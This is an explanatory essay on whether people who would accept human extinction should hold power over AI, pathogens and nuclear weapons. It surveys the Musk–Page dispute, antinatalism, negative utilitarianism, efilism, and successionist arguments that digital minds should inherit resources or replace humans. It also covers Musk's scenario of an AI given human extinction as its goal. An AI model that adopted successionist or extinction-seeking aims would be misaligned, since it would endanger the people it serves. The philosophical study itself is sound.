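# Should leaders who would accept human extinction be kept out of decisions about powerful technology?

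## How the question arose and what it asks

The question is whether people who would accept human extinction should hold power over technologies that could cause it, namely artificial intelligence (AI), engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. It has drawn attention recently mainly because some of the people who build, finance or write about AI have suggested that humanity need not last forever. Critics want to keep such people out of important decisions about these technologies. Others think nobody should lose a post over a philosophical opinion, even a bleak one.

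An *extinction-tolerant view* is any view on which human extinction would be good, neutral, or acceptable for the sake of something else. The term is deliberately broad enough to cover both a philosopher who thinks nobody would be harmed if people stopped having children and humanity died out peacefully, and an engineer who would accept the loss of the species if better minds replaced it. These two have little in common, and much of the dispute comes from treating them as alike.

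### The quarrel, the warning and the pause

The episode people cite most often is an argument between two friends, Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, and Larry Page, the co-founder of Google and its chief executive at the time. They were discussing where AI would lead at Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley in July 2015. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times account whose reporters spoke to two of the guests, says that Page expected humans to merge with intelligent machines. He said that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win. Musk replied that the machines would then destroy humanity. Page called him a "speciesist" for favouring humans over the digital life-forms of the future. The word comes from animal ethics, where it means someone who unfairly favours his own species.

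Accounts differ on the date of the quarrel. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, which Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'* summarises, places it at Musk's 2013 birthday party, and Fortune (2023), drawing on Isaacson, gives the same year. The later date, 2015, seems more likely. Metz and colleagues could ask guests, and Musk gave 2015 when he testified in court in April 2026, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. Fortune also reports that Page was still saying in 2014 that he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity, which is hard to reconcile with a friendship that ended in 2013. The two men may also have had the argument more than once.

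What Page said matters more than when he said it, but the evidence for it is thinner. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* reports a much stronger version from Musk's court testimony. Musk said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page had answered that this would be fine so long as AI survived. Metz and colleagues report the merger and the competition but no such statement, so the strong version of the best-known example of a technology leader who would accept human extinction rests on the word of a former friend. Musk also had an interest in the case. He was suing OpenAI, the laboratory behind ChatGPT, which he had co-founded in 2015, for betraying its charitable mission, and he told the jury that OpenAI existed because Page had called him a speciesist. Metz and colleagues give him a second motive, which is that he was angry at losing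 DeepMind, an AI company he had invested in, when Google bought it. The jury sided with OpenAI, as KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) records, although the lawsuit was about OpenAI's mission and not about Page's opinions.

In a podcast released on 31 October 2023, hours before he flew to the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Musk told the comedian Joe Rogan that some environmentalists were "extinctionists" who regarded humanity as a plague. Wright, in *Elon Musk*, reports that Musk gave Les Knight, the founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, as his example and claimed that some people at technology firms thought the same way. Musk warned that such people might program an AI with human extinction as its utility function, the quantity it works to maximise. The AI would conclude, as Knight had, that no people would be better than eight billion, and "engineer that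 outcome". The Kenyan newspaper The Star observed at the time that few people shared this interpretation of the threat.

Knight is an odd person to treat as a threat. He thinks the best thing humans can do for the planet is to stop having children, and his movement, whose motto is "May we live long and die out", endorses no method that would cause suffering or cut a life short. Musk imagined a machine going from "a world without people would be better" to "so get rid of the people". A machine might do that, but Knight does not, and a rule aimed at people has to distinguish those who hold only the first view from those who also accept the second.

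Musk has also used the word "extinctionist" loosely. Gizmodo quoted him describing a fight between "Expansionist and Extinctionist philosophies", and The New York Sun's *Elon Musk Claims Kamala Harris Is an ‘Extinctionist’* reports that he went on to apply the label to Harris, then the US vice president. A hostile committee could also use Musk's own words against him. While presenting a new chatbot from his company xAI, he predicted that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but added that even if it was not, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen" (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*).

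Peter Thiel co-founded PayPal, was the first major investor in DeepMind and has been an important patron of Vice President JD Vance. In June 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat suggested to him that he would surely prefer the human race to endure. Thiel said "Uh", then that he did not know, then that the question contained many others. When Douthat asked more bluntly whether the human race should survive, Thiel said yes, and added that he would also like us to "radically solve these problems". *The Billionaires Are Abandoning Humanity* (Heer, 2025) prints the exchange and notes that Douthat had just been asking about people in AI who hope to create a successor species, or to merge mind and machine. "Endure" could therefore have meant that people like us go on living, or that something descended from us does.

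Commentators interpreted Thiel's answer in line with their expectations. Heer concluded that Thiel and his fellow billionaires were sick of the human species. WORLD's *Peter Thiel talks about the Antichrist* assumed that Thiel wants humanity to survive and attributed his hesitation to his belief that fear of catastrophe is itself dangerous, since it could bring to power someone who promises safety in exchange for freedom. The philosopher Émile Torres, a persistent critic of Silicon Valley's ideas about the future, came closer to what Thiel went on to say. In *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Torres (2025) reads him as wanting to turn humans into immortal creatures quite unlike ourselves, but notes that he would rather keep his body than become a computer program and does not seem to favour replacing people with separate AIs. Torres still counts this as pro-extinctionism.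 That classification is contestable, and several seconds of hesitation followed by a "yes" would be weak evidence for it without the rest of the interview.

The question has since come up in employment and policy. An xAI employee left the company over his posts about AI philosophy, and AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) urges the US government not to let beliefs that recommend human extinction guide the development of AI.

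### Going extinct and being extinct

Distinguishing *going extinct* from *being extinct* clears up much of the confusion in these episodes. Going extinct is a process, such as a war, a pandemic, or a century in which fewer and fewer people have children, and being extinct is the state that follows, in which there are no humans. The difference is roughly that between dying and being dead. Someone can dread a painful death but not much mind the prospect of no longer existing, while someone else can dread both.

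There is wide agreement that the process of going extinct would be bad at least insofar as it made people suffer or killed them early against their will. Torres calls this the consensus view, and even most of those who would welcome an Earth without people accept it. People disagree about whether the resulting state, a world without humans, would be bad, and Torres sorts their answers into three positions.

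Torres uses a thought experiment to separate them. World A has eleven billion inhabitants and World B has ten billion. The same catastrophe kills ten billion people in each, leaving one billion survivors in A and none in B. Torres asks whether the catastrophe is worse in B.

On the *equivalence view*, it is not. Extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it causes, and these are the same in both worlds. The absence of later humans adds nothing bad, because nobody is left to miss them. So if everyone freely decided not to have children, and no one suffered as a result, the end of the species would not be bad at all. An equivalence theorist can still think that a violent extinction would be the worst possible catastrophe, since no other could kill so many people. They can also count the despair of a last generation that knows it is the last as part of what makes extinction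 bad.

On the opposing *further-loss view*, the deaths are terrible in both worlds, but B is worse because it also loses whatever would have come afterwards: happy lives, art, science, and projects that take many generations to finish. How much worse depends on how much one expects from the future, and some holders of this view expect so much that they consider the ten billion deaths the smaller part of the loss. They count the lost future as a loss however humanity ends. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw nothing wrong in one person's celibacy but thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

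People who hold the *pro-extinctionist view* think it would be better if humanity no longer existed, whatever one thinks of how it ended. Most would call the killing in World B an atrocity and would have tried to prevent it. But they would consider the world afterward an improvement, because human misery has ended or because humans no longer disturb the rest of nature.

A graph of badness against the number of dead can show how these views differ. The three camps can agree that the line rises as more people die, up to the last death. At that point the equivalence theorist's line goes flat, the further-loss theorist's rises sharply and the pro-extinctionist's turns down.

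"Human extinction" can mean different things. Torres distinguishes *terminal extinction*, in which our species dies out, from *final extinction*, in which it dies out and leaves no successors. Some writers count any sufficiently worthy descendants, including machines, as part of humanity. They can sincerely say that human extinction must never happen and still be comfortable with the end of *Homo sapiens*. If Musk's testimony is right, Page also thought the loss of humans would be fine as long as AI survived. The further-loss view offers less protection than it seems to, because a person who fears losing a great future may come to believe that machines would have a greater one.

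Someone who holds an extinction-tolerant view does not necessarily oppose human survival. Torres leans towards the equivalence view, and so meets the wide definition with respect to a painless and voluntary end. But Torres also wants serious measures against extinction-level catastrophes because they would kill billions of people.

### Four questions in one

Whether leaders who would accept human extinction should be kept out of decisions about powerful technology depends on which view they hold, which role they would fill, what kind of exclusion is proposed, and who would impose it. A hypothetical virologist sits on a board that reviews proposals for research on dangerous pathogens. She is an antinatalist, meaning she believes it is morally wrong to bring new people into existence.

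If the virologist objects only to procreation, she has the same reason as her colleagues to prevent a laboratory leak, which would kill people who already exist. But if she agrees with the Gaia Liberation Front, a fringe group that calls for exterminating humanity with engineered pathogens, hardly anyone would want her in the laboratory. In either case she may believe that the Earth would be better off without people, so a rule based on this belief alone would treat both cases the same way.

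Even if she holds the milder view, her role matters. If her job is to audit the board's travel expenses, the question hardly arises. As one of nine members whose votes are on record, she can do little harm even if her colleagues have misjudged her. But if she alone approves experiments, or controls access to the stored strains, she holds a *high-stakes role*, one whose holder can materially change the chance of a catastrophe for humanity. Someone who had no objection to her being on the board might reasonably want more assurance in that case.

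The kind of exclusion matters as much. *Exclusion* means keeping a person out of a high-stakes role, or out of particular decisions, because of a view they hold. The virologist could lose her seat, or she could keep it and step aside from one vote, say on an experiment that might make a virus spread more easily. Stepping aside in this way is called *recusal*. A lighter measure is *disclosure*, under which she has to state her view but nobody may bar her for it. A colleague who would resign in protest at her dismissal might accept recusal or disclosure with little objection.

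The question also includes who would do the excluding. A university that picks the members of its own board has considerable discretion. If a legislature writes the bar into law, the state makes belief a condition of holding a public function. If the virologist's antinatalism is part of her faith, that law begins to look like a *religious test*, which makes office depend on professing or rejecting a religious belief. Her peers might also decline to nominate her, without any rule. Some people cannot be excluded in any of these ways. Page was running Google when he argued with Musk, who had no means of removing him and helped to start a rival laboratory.

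The main answers range from a general ban to no ban at all. Some people would bar anyone who would accept human extinction from every high-stakes role. A narrower proposal would bar only those who would accept a violent or imposed extinction, not those who would accept only a voluntary one. Others would ask only for disclosure, or for recusal from particular decisions. Defenders of freedom of belief hold that only conduct can disqualify a person, not opinions about the value of humanity. Still others would limit the powers of the role instead of screening for beliefs, so that no one person could make a decision that puts everyone at risk.

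## Antinatalism and other views on which a painless end of humanity is no loss

The virologist on the pathogen board was an antinatalist. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls David Benatar, a South African philosopher, probably the most influential defender of antinatalism today. He argues in small steps, several of which most people would accept, that humanity should die out. But he thinks it would be wrong to kill anyone to bring that about.

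### Benatar's asymmetry

Benatar (2006), in *Better Never to Have Been*, argues that coming into existence is always a serious harm. He compares Scenario A, in which a person X exists, with Scenario B, in which X never exists. Pain and pleasure are both present in A and both absent in B, which gives four conditions to evaluate.

| | Scenario A: X exists | Scenario B: X never exists |
|---|---|---|
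| Pain | (1) Present: bad | (3) Absent: good, even though nobody enjoys that good |
| Pleasure | (2) Present: good | (4) Absent: not bad, unless somebody is missing out on it |

Hardly anyone disputes the left-hand column. The argument depends on the right-hand column, where Benatar treats pain and pleasure differently. He holds that the absence of pain is good even if no one exists to appreciate it, but that the absence of pleasure is bad only if someone is deprived of it, and a person who never exists is not deprived of anything.

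The conclusion comes from comparing the cells in each row. In the pain row, Scenario B is better than Scenario A. In the pleasure row, X's pleasures in A are good for X, but B is no worse for lacking them. B therefore has an advantage over A and no disadvantage, so existence harms X. The amounts of pleasure and pain make no difference. David Boonin, one of Benatar's critics, imagined a Lucky Child whose life would contain a million units of pleasure and only 100 of pain. In *Every Conceivable Harm*, a 2012 reply to several critics, Benatar allows that this child may be lucky compared with other children, but not lucky enough if he actually comes into existence.

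Benatar calls cell 3 "good" only in the sense that no pain is better than the pain in Scenario A, judged by the interests of the person who exists there. "Not bad" in cell 4 likewise means no worse than the pleasure beside it. He regards both cells as neutral in themselves, and does not think that an empty planet contains something valuable. He illustrates the pleasure row with two people. Sick often falls ill but recovers quickly, while Healthy never falls ill and lacks the capacity for quick recovery. The capacity is good for Sick, but Healthy is no worse off without it.

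Benatar's main reason for accepting the right-hand column is that it explains four other judgments that many people share. First, we have a duty not to create a child who would be miserable, but no duty to create one who would be happy. Second, it makes sense to decide against having a child because the child would suffer, but it is odd to have one for the child's own benefit. Third, parents can regret, for a suffering child's sake, that they had him, but nobody can regret, for the sake of a child who would have been happy, that he never existed. Fourth, we are sad about people suffering in distant places, but we do not grieve for the happy people who might have lived on uninhabited islands.

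The most natural objection is that Benatar applies a double standard. If absent pleasure is not bad because nobody misses it, then absent pain should not be good, because nobody feels the relief. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz proposes treating the two alike, so that absent pain is merely "not bad" and absent pleasure merely "not good". Benatar replies that symmetrical values cannot explain asymmetrical judgments. If absent pleasures counted against non-existence, he argues, we would have to regret the missing islanders. We would also have to regret the absence of "shmersons", imaginary beings who would get great pleasure from putting their fingers in their ears, which he finds bizarre.

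This argument works against people who share his judgment about the islands. Others can give up that judgment, as Skott Brill does when he suggests that perhaps we should regret that happy people were not created. People who hold the further-loss view often regret the same thing on a much larger scale.

In *Benatar and Beyond*, Draper (2023) grants all four cells and still denies the conclusion, which makes this objection more damaging. Suppose that Jane Doe would have an exceptionally good life. Draper proposes that her pain would be bad unconditionally, but that her pleasure has value only if she exists at some time. The right standards for comparing her existence with her non-existence then depend on which is actual. If Jane exists, her pleasures count and far exceed her pains, so her existence is better. If she never exists, her pleasures count for nothing, so her non-existence is better.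 Benatar gets his result by using only the standard common to both cases, that pain is bad. Draper would give both sets of standards equal weight, partly because this avoids telling people with very good lives that they would have been better off never existing. The two outcomes then cannot be ranked, and the case against having children does not follow. Unlike Metz's reply, Draper's leaves Benatar's four supporting judgments in place.

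Benatar's second argument, which does not need the asymmetry, is that most lives are much worse than the people living them believe. He thinks people misjudge their lives because they remember the good more readily than the bad, get used to misfortune, and compare themselves with others who have the same troubles. Even someone who rejects all this must admit that any child might suffer something terrible, so he compares having a child to playing Russian roulette with the gun aimed at someone else. If the asymmetry holds, every child is harmed by being born, but some are harmed even if it fails. The harm also multiplies over generations. In the book, Benatar calculates that a couple will have 88,572 descendants over ten generations if every couple has three children.

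### Extinction without killing

Antinatalists hold that nobody should have children. If everyone acted on this view, humanity would be gone in little more than a century. Benatar thinks it would be better if humanity became extinct "as a result of there being no new people". Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, points out that for an antinatalist, choosing survival is wrong even if all the later people would have been happy and their existence would have made nobody else worse off.

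Benatar strictly limits the acceptable means of bringing about extinction. Crooked Timber's *Better Never to Have Been* (2008), a discussion of his book, lists refraining from having children and choosing to have an abortion as permissible, but not murder or forced abortion. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, reports that Benatar distinguishes a "killing-extinction" from a "dying-extinction" and accepts only the second.

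A dying-extinction could still be horrible for the last people alive, who would grow old with no younger workers to produce their food or nurse them. Benatar admits that they would suffer a great deal, and according to Torres he thinks their misery might justify creating some new people so that the population shrinks over several generations instead of one. He calls this *phased extinction*. The concession is awkward because, by his own account, each of these extra children suffers a serious harm for the benefit of others. Quillette's *The Anti-Natalist Paradox* (2018) criticizes him for treating the final population as a single block and ignoring who would bear the burden in a world where people have very unequal access to the essentials of life. This is a fair criticism of the plan, but it would be unfair to conclude that he does not mind how the last people fare, because he proposed phasing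 for their sake.

Benatar argues that a life can be worth continuing even if it was not worth starting, so his view that life is bad does not imply that people should end their lives. People who already exist usually have a very strong interest in existing, which someone who does not exist lacks. For example, the prospect of being born without a limb might be a reason not to start a life, but it would be a poor reason to end one.

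Rafe McGregor and Ema Sullivan-Bissett argued that Benatar's asymmetry nevertheless leads to *pro-mortalism*, which they define as the view that suicide is always or almost always preferable to continued existence. They reasoned that death ends a person's pain, which is good, and also ends his pleasure, which is not bad if nobody remains to miss it. Benatar answers that death deprives the person who would have enjoyed those pleasures had he lived. Followers of the ancient philosopher Epicurus deny this, because they think that death cannot harm someone who no longer exists. Benatar does not claim to have refuted them, but he says that very few people agree with them and that anyone who does, whatever he thinks about having children, must accept that killing does not harm the victim.

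Benatar's opposition to killing does not depend only on that argument. In May 2025 a man who, Lawfare reports, identified as a "promortalist" bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. In a Philosophical Salon article responding to the press coverage, Benatar wrote that killing also violates people's right to decide when their own lives have become worse than death. He opposes violence in the cause of antinatalism and thinks people should have a legal right to have children, though he thinks exercising it is wrong.

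### The ruler with a painless weapon

*Negative utilitarianism* is the view that reducing suffering is the only, or the overriding, moral aim. Karl Popper suggested something close to it in 1945, when he proposed that public policy should aim at the least avoidable suffering instead of the greatest happiness. R. N. Smart replied in a short note in the journal *Mind* in 1958, imagining a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Using the weapon would prevent all future human suffering, since everyone now living would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying naturally, and so would their descendants. A ruler whose only aim is to reduce suffering would therefore have a duty to use it. Smart thought this would obviously be wicked, and concluded that negative utilitarianism must be false.

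Benatar would oppose a ruler painlessly killing everyone, because the ruler would be taking billions of lives without asking anyone. He mentions negative utilitarianism as one possible route to antinatalism but says that he is not a utilitarian. Negative utilitarians need another way to avoid endorsing the killing, and their defenders have offered several.

One is to add *side constraints*, limits on what a person may do even for the best result. Someone may think that a world without suffering would be the best outcome and also that nobody may murder to bring it about. Simon Knutsson, a philosopher who gives priority to suffering, has written that "an empty world is the best possible world", although, as Torres notes, he would not call such a world good. Knutsson also praises a theory by the philosopher Clark Wolf that ranks outcomes first by how much misery they contain and uses other principles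 only to break ties. This theory ranks an empty world above any world with even one miserable person, however happy everyone else may be. But a ranking of outcomes does not by itself require anyone to produce the best one, so it can be combined with a constraint against killing. Reducing suffering is then no longer the only thing that matters, so this reply gives up the pure view that Smart attacked.

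A second reply is that negative utilitarians have practical reasons to cooperate with other people, nearly all of whom want humanity to survive. A negative utilitarian who worked against them would provoke fierce opposition and lose allies who might have helped to reduce torture, disease or the mistreatment of animals. Brian Tomasik, a writer who is mainly concerned with suffering, has long recommended cooperating with people who have other values, for similar reasons. This is sensible advice for an activist, but it applies less to Smart's ruler, who will need no allies once he has used the weapon.

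Another reason not to use the weapon is that it might not work as intended. It could leave survivors in a ruined world, or kill the humans and leave wild animals to suffer with nobody to help them. David Pearce, a negative utilitarian, hopes that biotechnology will eventually abolish suffering, and people have to be alive to develop it. Smart can stipulate these problems away, so they do not answer his philosophical argument, but they give some indication of how a negative utilitarian would behave in a real post. However, someone restrained only by doubt that the weapon will work becomes less restrained as weapons improve.

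The remaining option is to weaken the view, so that suffering counts for more than happiness without always overriding it. In a simple version, a world's value is *H* − *kS*, where *H* is the total happiness, *S* the total suffering and *k* the extra weight on suffering. An empty world is worth zero. If *k* is 2, a world with 300 units of happiness and 100 of suffering is worth 100, and the ruler should leave it alone. If *k* is 4, the same world is worth −100, and the view again implies that the ruler should use the weapon, which was Smart's objection. Two people who agree on *k* can still disagree about the weapon if one thinks the world contains much more misery than the other does.

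Defenders add that Smart's problem is not theirs alone, since total utilitarianism can also recommend killing everyone if happier beings would take their place.

### Efilists and voluntary extinctionists

A few people accept Smart's conclusion. *Efilism* (from "life" spelled backwards) combines antinatalism with pro-mortalism and aims to end all life that can feel. Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, a hostile account by Torres, traces it to negative utilitarianism and says that efilists would press a "big red button" that erased the world, without consulting anyone. Torres quotes one leading advocate as saying that "probably anything is justifiable" if it would end suffering, and that if slowly skinning every living thing were the only way, he would hate it but say it had to be done. Torres has picked out some of the worst remarks, and other efilists may be milder. The movement has perhaps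 a few hundred adherents.

Benatar's asymmetry also covers all sentient beings, so he and the efilists agree to a surprising extent about which lives should never have started. They disagree about ending lives that have already begun. Benatar thinks death is a grave harm and that people have a right to choose when to face it, but neither reason would stop the advocate Torres quotes from ending existing lives.

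Les Knight's Voluntary Human Extinction Movement acts for the sake of the rest of nature. Knight would be pleased with an Earth covered in forests and full of animals that eat one another, but an efilist would think that most of the suffering was still going on. According to Truthdig, the movement's members do not want intelligent machines to inherit the Earth either, because a successor species might carry on the destruction.

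The two also take opposite positions on coercion, which Knight's movement rejects. An environmental motive does not guarantee this restraint. The Gaia Liberation Front has the same motive but wants engineered pathogens released in waves so that nobody survives.

Pro-extinctionists can favour technological progress. The nineteenth-century German philosopher Eduard von Hartmann thought existence was so full of suffering that all life in the universe should end. He had no idea how to do this, so, according to Torres, he wanted humanity to press on with science and civilisation until somebody discovered a method.

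### Peace, a 99% war and a 100% war

The equivalence view holds that extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it causes. It is much more ordinary than any of these views, and philosophers have reached it from different moral theories. Jan Narveson, a utilitarian who counts only what happens to people who exist, concludes that we have no obligation to keep the species going. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns starts from T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds roughly that an act is wrong if it violates a principle nobody could reasonably reject. She argues that nobody could reasonably reject a principle permitting humanity to die out if this caused no involuntary harm to the people now alive.

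Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, devised the best-known test of the view in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. He compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills 100%. Everyone can agree that each outcome is worse than the one before. Parfit asked which difference is greater, the one between peace and the 99% war or the one between the 99% war and the 100% war.

In a population of eight billion, the 99% war kills 7.92 billion people and leaves 80 million alive, and the 100% war kills those 80 million too. If only deaths count, as on the equivalence view, the first 7.92 billion deaths are 99 times as bad as the last 80 million. Parfit thought the loss of the last 80 million was much worse, because it also destroys everything the survivors and their descendants would have gone on to do. Torres recounts an estimate by the astronomer Carl Sagan that 500 trillion more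 people could live on Earth over the next ten million years. If losing each of those lives is as bad as a death, the loss of the last 80 million is about 63,000 times as bad as the first 7.92 billion deaths.

The difference would affect how a leader spends money. Suppose a government can fund either a deep shelter in which 5,000 people would survive a total war and later repopulate the Earth, or a treaty that makes such a war slightly less likely. An equivalence theorist would value the shelter only for the 5,000 lives it would save, and so would easily prefer the treaty. Someone who agrees with Parfit may prefer the shelter, though both would care about preventing the war.

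An equivalence theorist would presumably accept humanity ending through voluntary childlessness, even if a superintelligent AI had persuaded everyone with good arguments, as in an example of Torres's. An instantaneous, painless killing of everyone is harder to classify, and Torres thinks the verdict may again depend on Epicurus's claim that death does not harm the person who dies. If death does harm that person, the killing is a catastrophe. An equivalence theorist who agrees with Epicurus would need another objection, such as the lack of consent.

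### Three choices

Most of these people would refuse to press the button, so it is a poor test of them. A risky experiment is a better test, because it offers some benefit and nobody intends the deaths it could cause.

Suppose the virologist's board has to vote on research that would probably yield a vaccine and save a million lives, but carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a leak that kills everyone. With eight billion people alive, the expected loss is 800,000 lives. An equivalence theorist who simply adds up lives will vote yes, because the vaccine would save 200,000 more than that. On the further-loss view, using Sagan's number, the same risk adds an expected loss of 50 billion future lives, which the vaccine does not come close to offsetting unless it also prevents some other extinction. The two views would therefore lead to different decisions about the laboratory, even though the equivalence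 theorist need not be callous and may have counted the living more carefully.

An antinatalist thinks every birth is a harm, and the leak would prevent all later births. If she counts this as a benefit, she could approve an experiment that would save far fewer people. If she follows Benatar and refuses to pursue extinction by killing, she should leave that benefit out, and then she has the same reasons for caution as the equivalence theorist. A strict negative utilitarian has no rule against pursuing extinction by killing. He would weigh the agony of the pandemic, and the chance that it leaves survivors in misery, against all the human suffering that would otherwise follow, and he might count the small chance of extinction in the experiment's favour.

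The table gives the likely answers. Those about the experiment are inferences from the views, and individual holders may differ.

| View | Having no children | Permitting the risky experiment | Pressing a button that painlessly ends humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benatar's antinatalism | Morally required, but not by law | Only if it protects the living on balance, provided that prevented births do not count as a benefit | No, because death is a serious harm and killing violates rights |
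| Voluntary Human Extinction Movement | Encouraged, never forced | Probably not, since it could cause suffering and cut lives short | No, because it cuts lives short |
| Equivalence view | Permitted, even if everyone does it | Yes, if the expected benefit to the living exceeds the risk to them | No, though a holder who thinks death harms nobody needs a different reason |
| Strict negative utilitarianism | Required, unless having a child would reduce suffering overall | Yes, if it lowers expected suffering; extinction may count in favour | Yes, if it really would work |
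| Negative utilitarianism with side constraints | Usually recommended | Depends on whether the constraints cover risks as well as deliberate killing | No |
| Weaker negative utilitarianism | Depends on how the child's life is likely to go | Depends on the weight given to suffering | No, unless suffering outweighs happiness after weighting |
| Efilism | Required | Yes, if it brings the end of sentient life closer | Yes, though a button for all sentient life would be better |
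| Further-loss view, for comparison | Permitted for individuals, a disaster if universal | No, unless the benefit is enormous or the research also lowers the risk of extinction | No |

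## Views on which humans may give way to AI

The further-loss view can support replacing humans if machines would likely bring about a greater future. *Successionism* is the view that AI should replace humanity, or that it would be acceptable if it did. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* credits the term to the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 described several ways of reaching this view.

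Most successionists argue either from wellbeing or from intelligence. Those who argue from wellbeing would be appalled if the AIs that succeeded humans felt nothing, while those who argue from intelligence might not think it mattered much.

### The argument from wellbeing

The argument from wellbeing has five premises:

1. An outcome is better the larger the sum of wellbeing it contains.
2. It makes no difference whose wellbeing it is, or whether the mind that has it runs on neurons or silicon.
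3. AIs could have wellbeing.
4. They could get far more wellbeing than humans out of the same energy, land or money.
5. Resources are limited, so whatever humans use is unavailable to AIs.

It follows that in the best outcome AIs get the resources, even if no humans remain. The first two premises come from *total utilitarianism*, the view that the right act is the one that yields the largest sum of wellbeing, whoever has it. The fourth is newer, and Shulman and Bostrom (2020) defend it at length in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. They use the term *super-beneficiary* for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing. It is another name for Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone to it.

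Shulman and Bostrom think there are many ways to build digital minds that get more wellbeing from resources than humans do. Software copies quickly, so a few digital minds could become billions in a fraction of a human lifetime. A mind on fast hardware might live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. It might also be capable of greater pleasure. An animal can lose all its future offspring in a few moments in a fire, while no single meal adds nearly as many, so evolution would have favored making the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. An engineer could design a mind without that imbalance. And if wellbeing consists in getting what one wants, an engineer could build a mind whose only wish is already satisfied, such as a wish that there be at least fourteen stars.

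They also give a figure that can be used in an example. Suppose there are 1,000 units of energy to divide, and each could either keep one human alive for a month or run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 months of digital life. Suppose also that a month of life is equally good for either kind of mind.

| Division of 1,000 units | Months of human life | Months of digital life | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
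| All to humans | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Half each | 500 | 60,000 | 60,500 |
| 1% to humans | 10 | 118,800 | 118,810 |
| All to digital minds | 0 | 120,000 | 120,000 |

Each unit of energy moved from humans to AI takes away one month of human life and supports 120 months of AI life. This ratio holds through the last unit because the extra energy can go to new minds instead of minds that already have enough. If it went only to existing minds, diminishing returns would normally stop the transfer at some point, since a second dinner does a person less good than the first.

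The digital minds in this example have a stronger claim than humans because they are numerous and each needs few resources, not because any of them is happier than a human. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate this case with one in which a single mind benefits more than any human could. The objection has some force, because a person might accept that one being with much deeper needs has a stronger claim than he has, and still deny that many modest claims add up to a stronger one.

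Shulman and Bostrom write that once super-beneficiaries exist, a simple utilitarian who could count on everyone's compliance should give them everything and "let humanity perish if we are no longer instrumentally useful". They are describing what one theory implies, though a hostile reader could easily quote the line as their recommendation. They propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. A total utilitarian would find this about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to make the world astronomically richer, so humans might like the compromise nearly as much as keeping everything.

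The compromise depends heavily on that expectation. If there were still only 1,000 units, humans' 0.01% share would be a tenth of a unit, enough to keep one person alive for three days. The economy would have to grow 10,000-fold before that share matched what humans had at the start. Someone also has to enforce the compromise after AIs outnumber and outthink the people it protects. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds who want to uphold it, and they compare the human privileges to the support people give to the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family. But they worry that there may be something wrong with designing minds to consent.

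People who reject utilitarianism face a version of the same problem. If AIs have moral status, qualify for the same basic income as humans and can copy themselves at will, the payment would soon fall below what a human needs to live. If they also had equal votes, they would soon control the budget. Avoiding this requires either favouring humans or limiting how fast AIs reproduce. Shulman and Bostrom think limits might be fair, because societies would also restrict human births if people could have a baby every few minutes.

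One can also reject an earlier step in the argument, the claim that there is any reason to create super-beneficiaries. Jan Narveson, whose utilitarianism leads him to accept voluntary extinction, held that "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people". An equivalence theorist who agrees with Narveson could accept humanity's voluntary extinction without regret, but would have no reason to build its replacement, and would have a reason not to if the replacement would harm people now alive. Someone who holds the further-loss view, however, may think that failing to build it would waste most of the future.

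### Stepping aside, and being pushed

Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues for replacement without relying on total utilitarianism. He assumes that we will be able to build minds with every morally important trait, including consciousness, and that it will be relatively easy to leave out human failings such as cruelty and the decay of old age.

Shiller's moral argument starts from the widely accepted view that it would be wrong to enrich ourselves a little by greatly harming future generations, for example through global warming. Our choices also affect which people are born, so the duty must be to avoid choosing a worse-off population over a better-off one, rather than to avoid making particular future people worse off than they would have been. Shiller thinks this commits us to choosing the better-off population whenever we would sacrifice comparatively little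 by doing so. He concludes that if artificial creatures would have much better lives than our children, and use fewer resources, we should "engineer the extinction of the human race".

Shiller proposes that humanity dwindle over some generations while artificial progeny keep the last people company. He rules out imposing the change on people against their wishes. He does not ask anyone to commit suicide and would not bar anyone from having children. He leaves open whether replacing humanity is a duty or merely "the good and decent thing".

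He considers the objection that struggle and imperfection give life depth. He replies that an engineer could include whatever imperfections are good for a mind, and that humans are unlikely to have ended up with exactly the right ones by luck. He doubts that medicine could perfect humans as easily as engineers could build something better from scratch, and adds that even perfected humans would need farmland. If diversity is valuable, he argues, artificial creatures could be more diverse than humans, and a token human community could survive in any case.

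A weaker point in Shiller's argument is the assumption that the sacrifice would be small. He measures it largely by how comfortable the last generation would be. A couple who badly want a child, or people who have given their lives to a language or religion that would end with them, might consider the sacrifice much greater, and his principle does not apply when the sacrifice is large. He also says the paper may be read as a *reductio*, an argument whose unacceptable conclusion shows that one of its assumptions is false.

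Shiller asks people to give way voluntarily, but total utilitarianism has no basic rule against forcing them. Smart's example of a ruler with a painless weapon, discussed in the previous section, was a problem for negative utilitarians. Knutsson (2019) replies in *The world destruction argument* that total utilitarians have the same problem. If someone could kill everyone on Earth and replace them with sentient machines whose total wellbeing would be even slightly greater, total utilitarianism implies that he should, even if the Earth is already a paradise.

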